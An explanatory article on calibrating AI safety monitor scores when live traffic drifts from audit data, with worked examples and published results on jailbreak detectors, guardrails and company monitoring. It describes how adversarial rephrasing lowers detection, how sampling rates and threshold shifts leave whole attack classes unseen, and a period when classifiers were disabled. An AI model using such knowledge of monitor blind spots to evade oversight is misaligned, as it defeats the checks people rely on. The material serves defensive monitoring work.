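# Keeping safety monitor scores calibrated when deployment traffic drifts from audit data

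## What is a monitor score, and what does it mean for it to be calibrated?

A safety monitor is a program that scores each input or output of an AI system for harm. Companies that run large language models use monitors to find misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, among millions of ordinary exchanges. Staff can't read them all, so the companies use the scores to choose which ones people review. A monitor is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 5 in 100 outputs with a score of 0.05 are harmful. A calibration check only covers the kind of traffic it was done on, and traffic changes as users and topics change and as people who want harmful help learn what the monitor flags. Statisticians call this drift or dataset shift. After it happens, a score of 0.05 may no longer mean a 5% chance of harm. Hospitals and banks dealt with this problem long before AI companies did.

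### From output to label

Some monitors are themselves language models that read a conversation and return a verdict. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the AI system's activations, the internal numbers it already computes while producing text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters on top of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe computes a harm score between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system flags a conversation at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold.

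Operators handle flagged traffic in different ways. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Google's Gemini models whose high scores can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal answer. It also reports tests of a version with two thresholds, in which traffic below the lower one passes, traffic above the upper one counts as an attack, and a larger language model decides the cases in between. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a combination of automated systems and human review. In the simplest arrangement, every flagged output joins a queue for audit, a careful review that ends in a label of harmful or harmless. The audit data are the labelled outputs that the operator uses to check the scores and set the threshold.

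The labels also involve judgement. Alfano and colleagues have a language model work through a fixed set of policy questions about each passage. The model assigns a label only if every remaining line of reasoning leads to the same verdict, so the most doubtful passages stay unlabelled.

The operator, usually the developer of the AI system, chooses the threshold and can start from a false-positive budget. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this as a quantile. For a budget of 1%, the operator scores a set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the level that only the top 1% exceed. Alfano and colleagues likewise set theirs to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Both groups call this "calibrating" the threshold, which is different from calibrating probabilities. A quantile threshold works with any score that ranks outputs sensibly, even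 if the score can't be read as a probability.

The unit over which a rate is measured also matters. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that an operator deploys a score together with a threshold and a rule for combining scores, and pays for review by the task or conversation. If a harmless conversation has ten independent chances of a false alarm at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

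The audit budget, the number of outputs that reviewers can examine in a given period, is a staffing decision. Teams often make this decision before choosing the threshold, which then has to fit the budget.

### A million outputs a week

Consider a service that produces one million outputs a week, of which 0.1% are harmful. That share is the base rate, and it means 1,000 harmful outputs among 999,000 harmless ones. Suppose that 80% of the harmful outputs score above the threshold (the detection rate, or true-positive rate) and that 1% of the harmless ones do too (the false-positive rate). The week then brings 800 true flags and 9,990 false ones. Reviewers face 10,790 audits, and 7.4% of these turn up harm. That percentage is the precision of the queue. With π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate:

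precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) = 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.074

Most of the monitor's flags are false, even though it catches four-fifths of harmful outputs and wrongly flags only one harmless output in a hundred, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Auditing the flagged outputs at ten minutes each takes about 1,800 hours. That is a week's work for 45 full-time reviewers, about 42 of whom would spend the week on false flags.

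Real systems can flag much less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% on production traffic for a system built at Anthropic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. On a million outputs, those rates would give 500 and 3,800 flags. A flag rate by itself doesn't measure how much harm gets through. If there were 1,000 harmful outputs a week, 500 flags could catch at most half of them.

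In the worked example, 200 harmful outputs go unflagged among the 989,210 that nobody audits, or about one in 5,000. Labels that exist only for flagged outputs are called selective labels, and the operator cannot learn anything directly about those 200 from them.

### Ranking and probability

A monitor's discrimination is how well its scores rank harmful outputs above harmless ones. It is easy to confuse with calibration, but a monitor can have either without the other.

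A monitor can rank outputs perfectly and still be miscalibrated. For example, if 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a monitor might give each harmful output a score of 0.4 and each harmless one 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 would separate the two groups without error, but the scores would be wrong as probabilities, because all of the outputs at 0.4 are harmful and none of those at 0.2 are. Adding up the scores to predict the number of harmful outputs would give 202 instead of 10. A monitor that gave all 1,000 outputs a score of 0.01 would be calibrated, since 1% of them are harmful, but its scores would be useless for choosing what to audit.

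*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the ranking of patients, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

Less extreme errors of this kind occur in practice. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which an earlier study had tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients about equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 selected 110. For an audit team,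 a similar error would make the review queue almost twice as long as planned, and ranking statistics would not reveal it.

A monitor score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. Alfano and colleagues' probe uses a logistic function to convert its output to that range, and its training gives harmful and harmless passages equal weight. This tends to produce scores that would be correct if half of all passages were harmful. In live traffic, where perhaps one in a thousand is, a passage with a raw score of 0.5 is far less than 50% likely to be harmful. The operator can correct this by recalibrating, which means fitting a new map from scores to probabilities without retraining the monitor. If the map preserves the order of the scores, recalibration does not change discrimination, so it cannot correct poor ranking.

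### How to measure it

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the monitor in the worked example gave one score to all flagged outputs and a lower score to all unflagged ones, its AUROC would be 0.895, but its precision would be 7.4%.

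Some authors call AUROC misleading for rare events because of such gaps. Van Calster and colleagues disagree in the 2024 guidance, arguing that AUROC measures ranking and shouldn't be used to measure anything else. That seems right, but most of the area under the curve covers thresholds that would give a monitor's operator too many false flags to handle. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the monitor in the example would produce 99,900 false flags a week.

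The simplest measure of calibration is the ratio of observed to expected events, or O:E ratio. The observed number is the count of harmful outputs, and the expected number is the sum of the predicted probabilities. A ratio above 1 means the scores are too low overall, and a ratio below 1 means they are too high. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23 on a new set of 894 patients, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The monitor with scores of 0.4 and 0.2 has a ratio of 10/202, or about 0.05. Some authors report the inverse, expected over observed, which reverses the meaning of values above and below 1. Either ratio can be close to 1 for a miscalibrated monitor, because scores that are too high can offset others that are too low.

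The calibration intercept and slope come from a regression of the labels on the scores, on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of harm = a + b × log-odds of score

To find the intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative value means that the scores are too high. When harm is rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the intercept can be converted to a multiplier on the score. An intercept of −0.69 means that the true risk is about half the score, and −2.3 means that it is about a tenth. To find the slope, the analyst estimates b as well. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower value means that the scores are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts nearly 100% for a group in which 75% have the event and nearly 0% for a group in which 25% do.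 ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93 in the new patients, which means that its probabilities were too low but their spread was about right.

A reliability curve, or calibration plot, shows detail that these summaries leave out. The analyst sorts outputs by score, divides them into groups, and plots the share of each group that proved harmful against the group's mean score. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends reporting the curve with the slope, the intercept and the O:E ratio, all with confidence intervals and ideally also for important subgroups.

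When harm is rare, the groups need to be chosen carefully. In the worked example, ten groups of equal size would hold 100,000 outputs each, and the whole audit queue would be a small part of the highest-scoring group. The plot would then have only one point for the region where the operator makes decisions. It is far more informative to use smaller groups within the queue and just below the threshold.

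Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the plot into one number. It is the average absolute difference between each group's mean score and its observed share of harm, weighted by the group's share of all outputs. Machine-learning papers often report ECE, but for rare harm it can be very low even when the scores are badly off. Lane (2025) explains why in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. If a model predicts 0.001 when the true frequency is 0.01, the prediction is too low by a factor of ten, but the difference used in the ECE is only 0.009.

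The effect appears in the million outputs if the unflagged ones have exactly the right scores and the flagged ones have a mean score of 0.5. The reviewers would then expect 5,395 harmful outputs in the queue and find 800, but the ECE would be only 0.01079 × (0.5 − 0.074), or about 0.005. A monitor that gave every output a score of zero would have a lower ECE, 0.001, and would catch nothing. One that gave every output the base rate would have an ECE of zero. *TCE* (2023), which proposes a measure based on statistical tests, reports the same problem on a heavily imbalanced dataset of web pages, where several models had small ECE values but none was well calibrated by the proposed measure. For a safety monitor, the O:E ratio among outputs near the threshold is a better guide than any average over all traffic.

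### From probability to threshold and workload

A calibrated probability makes it possible to derive the threshold from costs. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, H the harm that an audit averts if it is, and c the cost of the audit. An audit is worth its cost when

p × H > c, that is, when p > c/H

If an audit costs 10 dollars and catching a harmful output averts 500 dollars' worth of harm, the threshold is 2%, so the operator accepts up to 49 wasted audits for each useful one. The same rule applies in medicine. Surgeons often use a 10% threshold for ADNEX, which means they accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

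Van Calster and colleagues argue in the 2024 guidance that the threshold should follow from the consequences of the decision, and that choosing the value that maximises some statistic has no basis in decision theory. When asked about ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. There is little reason to expect closer agreement on how much preventing a cyberattack is worth. Developers seldom state a figure openly, but their choices often imply one. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates and not counts, at a base rate of 0.1% this treats one missed attack as being as bad as 100 false flags, which corresponds to a probability threshold of about 1%.

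The rule applies to outputs at the margin, just above the threshold. In the worked example, the week's audits cost 107,900 dollars and catch 800 harmful outputs, at about 135 dollars each, so the queue as a whole is well worth auditing if each catch averts 500 dollars of harm. But outputs just above the threshold are less likely to be harmful than the average one in the queue, and if their probability of being harmful is below 2%, the threshold is too low. Miscalibration matters here because, if scores overstate risk tenfold, a threshold of 2% lets in outputs with a true probability of 0.2%, and each catch at the margin costs 5,000 dollars to avert 500 dollars of harm.

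Calibrated scores also let the operator forecast the workload before an audit begins. The queue length is the number of outputs that score above the threshold. The sum of the probabilities in the queue is the expected number of true flags, and their mean is the expected precision. To forecast the following week's queue, the operator multiplies the expected traffic by the share of recent outputs above the threshold. If the audit budget covers only 5,000 outputs, reviewers take the 5,000 with the highest scores, and the lowest of those scores becomes the effective threshold. If that score is 6% when the cost rule gives 2%, it would be worth hiring more reviewers.

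### Three kinds of drift

All of these calculations assume that live traffic resembles the audit data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) writes the joint probability of data and label as the probability of the label times the distribution of the data given the label. If we apply this to monitor scores for outputs labeled harmful or harmless, live traffic can differ from the audit data in the base rate of harmful outputs, the distribution of scores among harmful outputs, or the distribution of scores among harmless outputs.

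In label shift, only the base rate changes. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) calls this prior probability shift and defines it by the condition that the distributions within each class stay the same. This is the easiest case to handle, because Bayes' theorem can correct the probabilities once the new base rate is known. By contrast, *Shift Happens* (2021) describes changes in the relationship between data and label as generally hard to adapt to.

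Benign drift is a change in the scores of harmless outputs. It can have innocent causes, such as new customers, a new language or longer documents. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on curated harmless prompts often exceeded their false-positive budgets on real users' prompts. Researchers would class many such cases as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the chance of harm for any given input does not. Even then, a monitor can lose its calibration, because many different inputs receive the same score and the mix of those inputs has changed.

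Adversarial drift is a change in the scores of harmful outputs caused by people trying to avoid detection. They rephrase requests, split them up or hide them in other material until the score falls below the threshold.

The table applies each kind of drift to the million outputs, with the threshold left where it was.

| | True flags | False flags | Audits | Precision | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
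| No drift | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 | 7.4% | 200 |
| Label shift: base rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | 400 | 9,995 | 10,395 | 3.8% | 100 |
| Benign drift: false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2% | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 | 3.8% | 200 |
| Adversarial drift: detection rate falls from 80% to 40% | 400 | 9,990 | 10,390 | 3.8% | 600 |

Precision falls by the same amount in all three cases. Benign drift nearly doubles the queue, so reviewers will notice it. The other two cases differ by only five audits a week, which is well within ordinary fluctuation, even though harm has halved in one and three times as much harm gets through in the other. Reviewers who see only flagged outputs cannot tell those two cases apart by the number of flags.

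These changes can be worse in combination. When a new way of evading the monitor spreads, more people may try it, so the base rate rises as the detection rate falls. If the base rate doubles and the detection rate halves, the queue holds 800 true flags and 9,980 false ones. Precision stays at 7.4%, but the number of harmful outputs missed rises from 200 to 1,200.

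## How far off are AI safety monitors when they meet real traffic?

AI safety monitors can have false-positive rates several times higher than intended when they move from test data to real users. The clearest public measurements come from researchers who ran jailbreak detectors on recorded conversations. AI companies have begun to publish figures for their own monitors, but these are hard to compare because each company checks its monitor against a different reference, which in one case is another AI model.

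### Thresholds set on curated prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model do something it would normally refuse. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four jailbreak detectors that use the internal state of the model under attack. One of them, MTK, has a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, and checks which of them are closest to the new prompt at each layer of the model. GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks for internal signs of refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe that they trained on MTK's reference prompts. They added perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, as a baseline. They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, which are open chat models with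 seven or eight billion parameters each.

For each combination of monitor and model, the threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. It was then applied to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat. On both, 19 of the 20 combinations flagged more than 5% of the harmless prompts, while HiddenDetect on Mistral flagged less than 5%. On ToxicChat, MTK flagged 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

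Two hundred prompts is a small sample, since the ten highest scores determine the threshold. Bad luck alone could push the actual false-positive rate up to an estimated 9%, but most of the combinations were above that. In a direct control, MTK's threshold was set on ToxicChat samples no larger than the Dolly set. The false-positive rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the gap was caused by the kind of prompt and not the number of prompts.

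Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. MTK and the probe probably scored Dolly prompts lower because 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly, so the detectors already had examples of harmless Dolly prompts. The individual prompts were kept separate, but that doesn't help if the whole collection has a recognisable style. An operator who trains a monitor and sets its threshold on the same collection runs the same risk.

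Some of the flags counted as false could have been real attacks, especially on WildChat, where an automatic process supplied the harmless labels. But removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak hardly changed the rates. Thresholds from ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than those from Dolly did, and thresholds from WildChat also worked better on ToxicChat than Dolly's did, although neither match was exact. An operator with no labelled traffic of its own yet is probably better off starting with other people's real conversations than with a curated set.

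One remedy is to reset the threshold using real prompts. Doing this with about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the new threshold was higher, so MTK detected fewer jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Llama-2, with detection rates averaged over twelve families of jailbreak.

| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection rate, Dolly threshold | Detection rate, ToxicChat threshold |
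|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Some of the losses on other models were larger. GradSafe's detection rate on Mistral fell from 75.4% to 35.0%, and the probe's on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. On real traffic, the detectors had reached the detection rates in the third column only by flagging far more than the 5% of harmless prompts that the operator had allowed for, so recalibration is not to blame for the losses.

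Detection can also be very sensitive to the exact threshold, which the averages don't show. One family of jailbreaks, SAA, adds a suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, at a threshold with a 5.4% false-positive rate, MTK caught 11.4% of these prompts. At a slightly lower threshold, with a 7.6% false-positive rate, it caught all of them, because most of their scores fell in a narrow range just below the first threshold. In a case like this, if scores on harmless traffic rose slightly and a routine adjustment brought the false-positive rate back down, the monitor could stop catching a whole class of attack.

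Adding examples of the missed attack, SAA, to MTK's reference prompts closed the gap on Llama-3 but made detection worse on Mistral. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

With a false-positive budget of 1%, as in the worked example, no detector that used model internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, about half the 80% in the example. But these are research detectors on small, fairly old models, and the figures may not carry over to the monitors that large companies run. The figures also don't measure harm directly, because a prompt counts as an attack if it comes from a known jailbreak collection, whether or not it works. In a check of 40 responses that an automatic judge had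 marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

### What the extra false flags cost

MTK's false-positive rate on ToxicChat was between 2.3 and 5.4 times its budget. If the monitor in the worked example missed its budget by a factor of three, towards the lower end of that range, its false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 3%. The week's harmless outputs would then produce 29,970 false flags, which would bring the queue to 30,770 with the 800 true flags included. Precision would fall from 7.4% to 2.6% with no increase in harmful use, and the queue would need 128 full-time reviewers instead of 45.

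If the operator kept the same 45 reviewers, they could audit about a third of the flags. A random third would include only about 280 of the 800 harmful outputs. Auditing the highest-scoring third would catch more, but it would in effect raise the threshold, and how many harmful outputs it missed would depend on how the scores are distributed. If harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves of the same width, and only the harmless ones have moved, returning to a false-positive rate of 1% would lower the detection rate from 80% to about 65%. The number of harmful outputs missed would rise from 200 to about 350. This estimate may be optimistic, because when Tehabsim and colleagues compared their results with a similar bell-curve model, several attack families had much lower detection rates than the model predicted.

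Benign drift also miscalibrates the scores. Suppose they were calibrated before the drift, when the mean score in the queue was 7.4%. If the new false flags have similar scores, the operator will expect about 2,280 harmful outputs in the longer queue, but reviewers will find 800, for an O:E ratio of 0.35. Until the audits come back, the operator could easily mistake the longer queue for a wave of attacks, because the number of flags and the predicted number of harmful outputs have both nearly tripled.

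Some developers use a second monitor to check what the first one flags. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a small-compute classifier that screens every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. More false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than straight to a refusal. Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold design for Gemini works similarly.

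A second stage reduces the extra review work that benign drift causes, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose it clears 90% of the false flags in the worked example and keeps 95% of the true ones. Before the drift, reviewers would receive 1,759 flags a week, and 43% of them would be correct. If drift raised the first stage's false-positive rate to 3%, they would receive 3,757, and 20% would be correct. That queue is manageable, but more than twice as long as planned. It would be even longer if the drift also made the second monitor less accurate, which is likely if both monitors were trained on similar data.

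### Ranking on unfamiliar data

Some operators can't audit their live traffic because privacy rules or contracts forbid staff to read customers' prompts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) look for a way to estimate a monitor's errors in this situation. The monitors they study, which they call guardrails, return only a yes-or-no verdict, and a separate model estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. These scores don't measure the probability of harm, but they are a useful test of whether ranking and calibration hold up when the data changes.

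Researchers at Microsoft assembled 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary prompts and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. They trained each estimator on 12 of the datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every dataset had served as the test. They used the datasets' own annotations as ground truth, converted to either "should be flagged" or "should not". The three guardrails, Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, had average accuracies of 58%, 68% and 69%. They missed between 46% and 59% of the inputs they should have flagged.

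Ranking held up fairly well. The best AUROC was 0.78, for a version of the language model Phi-4 fine-tuned to assess the guardrail GPT-OSS-Safeguard. When each unfamiliar dataset was sorted by this model's scores, the guardrail was right about 37 percentage points more often in the top fifth than in the bottom fifth. Calibration was much worse. Even the lowest ECE, from the same model, was 0.206, meaning its probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. A model that gave every decision a 100% chance of being correct would have had an ECE of 0.307. ECE is more informative here than it is for rare harm, because wrong decisions were common in this test.

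Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the scores can help an operator choose which decisions to check more closely, but are not reliable estimates of a guardrail's accuracy in production. With the best ranking for each guardrail, an operator could accept 24% to 36% of decisions without further checks and be wrong about at most 10% of those. However, Faulkner and colleagues found these cut-offs using the test data's labels, which an operator who is not allowed to read prompts would not have. A good ranking shows which decisions to check first, but the operator needs labels from the new traffic to know how many to check. Faulkner and colleagues also cite earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, in which estimators of this kind lost calibration on new data and examples from that data helped restore it.

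Leaving out a whole dataset is a bigger change than most services see from one week to the next. One of the 13 datasets contains only ordinary prompts and others contain only attacks, so the base rate of attacks could jump to 0% or 100% at the same time as the content changes. The result is probably a better guide to what happens when a company launches a new product, or first sells to a new kind of customer, than to gradual drift.

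### What AI companies disclose

Researchers can use labeled public datasets, but a company that monitors live traffic has to find its own standard for deciding which labels are correct, and its choice affects what its figures mean.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to find misuse of its Claude models. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority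 ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

These rates are close to those in the worked example, and far better than any that Tehabsim and colleagues measured at a 1% budget. But the 78% measures agreement between two AI systems, because the stronger classifier's flags serve as the ground truth. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier finds 800 of them, with no false flags. Self-assessment then catches 78% of those 800, or 624. It might also catch anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Some of its apparent false positives could also be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. This is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

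Agreement between two models can also be a poor guide to drift. If both wrongly flag a new kind of harmless request, they will keep agreeing while the number of false flags rises. An operator would need some human labels to notice.

Anthropic also monitors internal use of its models, as described in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The monitors work offline, reading records after the event without blocking anything. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the blog ai.rud.is, one monitor covers every response with extended reasoning from common agent software. Elsewhere, Anthropic samples 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools, and 0.02% of the remainder. A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 records a week to researchers for manual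 review.

In this case people supply the ground truth, but 50 records a week is a small sample for measuring a monitor. If half of them were real problems, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from about 36% to 64%, so only a large change would stand out in a single week. The sample would also exclude any traffic that the monitors didn't flag.

Sampling rates also limit what monitors can catch. If a problem appears in ten records and Anthropic samples 0.2% of records, there is a 2% chance that the monitor reads any of the ten. ai.rud.is notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in traffic sampled at that rate. A separate Anthropic post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on the company's frontier models.

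The same summary describes a failure that no calibration check would have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who provide feedback on Anthropic's models exchanged about 133 million messages with the models while the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were off. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of their flags, so there was no record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later had another model reread the transcripts it still held. Excluding deliberate safety tests, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. A sudden absence of flags can mean that a monitor has stopped working, so it deserves as much attention as a sudden increase.

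On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how developers built and tested a model, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to train and evaluate the classifier on restricted material from past cases. These cases are a more reliable standard than another model's labels, but they include only abuse that someone had already found.

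OpenAI's results also show how a detection rate can depend on the mix of cases. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues are chiefly concerned that some children may get less protection than others, but the gap also affects calibration. If 10% of the abuse images on a service were tagged as Black, and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, its overall detection rate would be 84%. If the share were 40%, the rate would be 77%, even with the same classifier and nobody trying to evade it.

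OpenAI also tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that each flag was about twice as likely to be right (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). The last figure follows from the other two, because the same number of correct flags among 52% as many total flags makes precision 1.9 times as high. This is good evidence that the classifier is better than the existing tool on OpenAI's traffic, but it doesn't show how high the classifier's precision is.

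Among early users of the classifier, fal reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are not comparable measures of precision, because fal's covers only high-confidence flags and invideo AI's counts bans, which depend on company policy as well as on the image. The two companies probably also receive different shares of abusive material.

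That share can greatly affect a monitor's precision. ROOST, whose free review software works with the classifier, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI uses the card to explain why precision on held-out test data can look very different on real traffic. One reason is the base rate. The monitor in the worked example would have a precision of 98.8% instead of 7.4% on a test set in which half the outputs are harmful.

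## What happens when the share of harmful outputs changes?

If only the base rate of harmful outputs changes, the monitor still catches the same share of harmful outputs and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones, but each score corresponds to a different probability of harm. An operator who knows the new base rate can correct every score with simple arithmetic, but finding that rate is harder. Several methods estimate it from unlabelled scores, and they work well when harmful and harmless outputs are both common. At a base rate of 0.1%, however, a small error in the false-positive rate can make the estimate useless.

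### Correcting the scores

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The odds that an output with a given score is harmful are the prior odds, π/(1 − π), times a likelihood ratio, which compares how often harmful and harmless outputs get that score. Label shift changes the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio. If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

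If a monitor's scores are calibrated on audit data in which 10% of outputs are harmful, the prior odds of harm are 1/9, and a score of 0.90 means odds of 9. In live traffic where only 0.1% of outputs are harmful, the prior odds are 1/999, which is 111 times lower. Dividing the score's odds by 111 gives 0.081, so an output with the same score now has a probability of 0.081/1.081, or about 0.075, of being harmful.

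*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a correction for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The same correction works for a monitor trained on an artificial mix of examples, such as the undersampled data that fraud teams use. If a probe's scores are calibrated for an even mix of harmful and harmless outputs, the correction turns a score of 0.5 into 0.001 when 0.1% of outputs are harmful.

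On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every score (−4.7 in the example above). A change in the base rate alone therefore moves the intercept of the calibration regression and leaves the slope at 1. If the slope has changed too, something other than the base rate has probably changed.

The correction doesn't change which outputs rank highest, so it matters mainly when the threshold comes from costs. The earlier example used a 2% threshold. If scores were calibrated at a base rate of 0.1% and the rate rises to 1%, outputs with an old score above about 0.2% are worth auditing. If the rate falls to 0.01%, only outputs with an old score above about 17% are.

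### What the queue looks like

The table shows the worked example at three base rates, with the threshold left where it was.

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Audits | Precision | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 17,900 | 44.7% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 | 7.4% | 200 |
| 0.01% | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 | 0.8% | 20 |

The review queue grows by about two-thirds if the share of harmful outputs rises tenfold, but shrinks by only 7% if the share falls to a tenth. After such a fall, reviewers would go through 126 flags to find each harmful output, up from 13 or 14. At $10 an audit, each catch would cost about $1,260, more than the $500 of harm it averts.

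Medical software has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition to detect early signs of cancer in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. The organisers tested the entries on images with a realistic share of disease. Several systems ranked images well, but every team's precision was below 4% at the high detection rates the organisers required.

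### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

The flag rate, the share of all outputs that the monitor flags, depends on the base rate. Harmful outputs contribute πd to it and harmless ones contribute (1 − π)f. Solving for π gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the worked example, the estimated share of harmful outputs is (0.01079 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 0.001. The estimate needs no new labels because the operator takes the detection rate and false-positive rate from the audit data and counts the flags in live traffic.

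Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, calls it the adjusted count. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it to correct for an automatic judge's errors.

Forman also explains why two simpler methods fail. Counting the flags gives 1.079%, more than ten times the true base rate. Adding up the scores as probabilities fails because the scores still reflect the audit data's base rate. For example, if 10% of the audit data were harmful, a calibrated monitor with only two scores would give flagged outputs 0.90 and unflagged outputs 0.022. In live traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, those scores would average 0.031, and the operator would expect 31,400 harmful outputs a week instead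 of the actual 1,000.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the formula to any number of classes. This would suit a monitor that sorts outputs into several kinds of harm. Their method, black-box shift estimation, starts with a confusion matrix **C**, a table of how often each predicted class occurs together with each true class in the labelled data. The operator then measures **μ**, the share of live outputs that the monitor assigns to each class, and solves

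**C** **w** = **μ**

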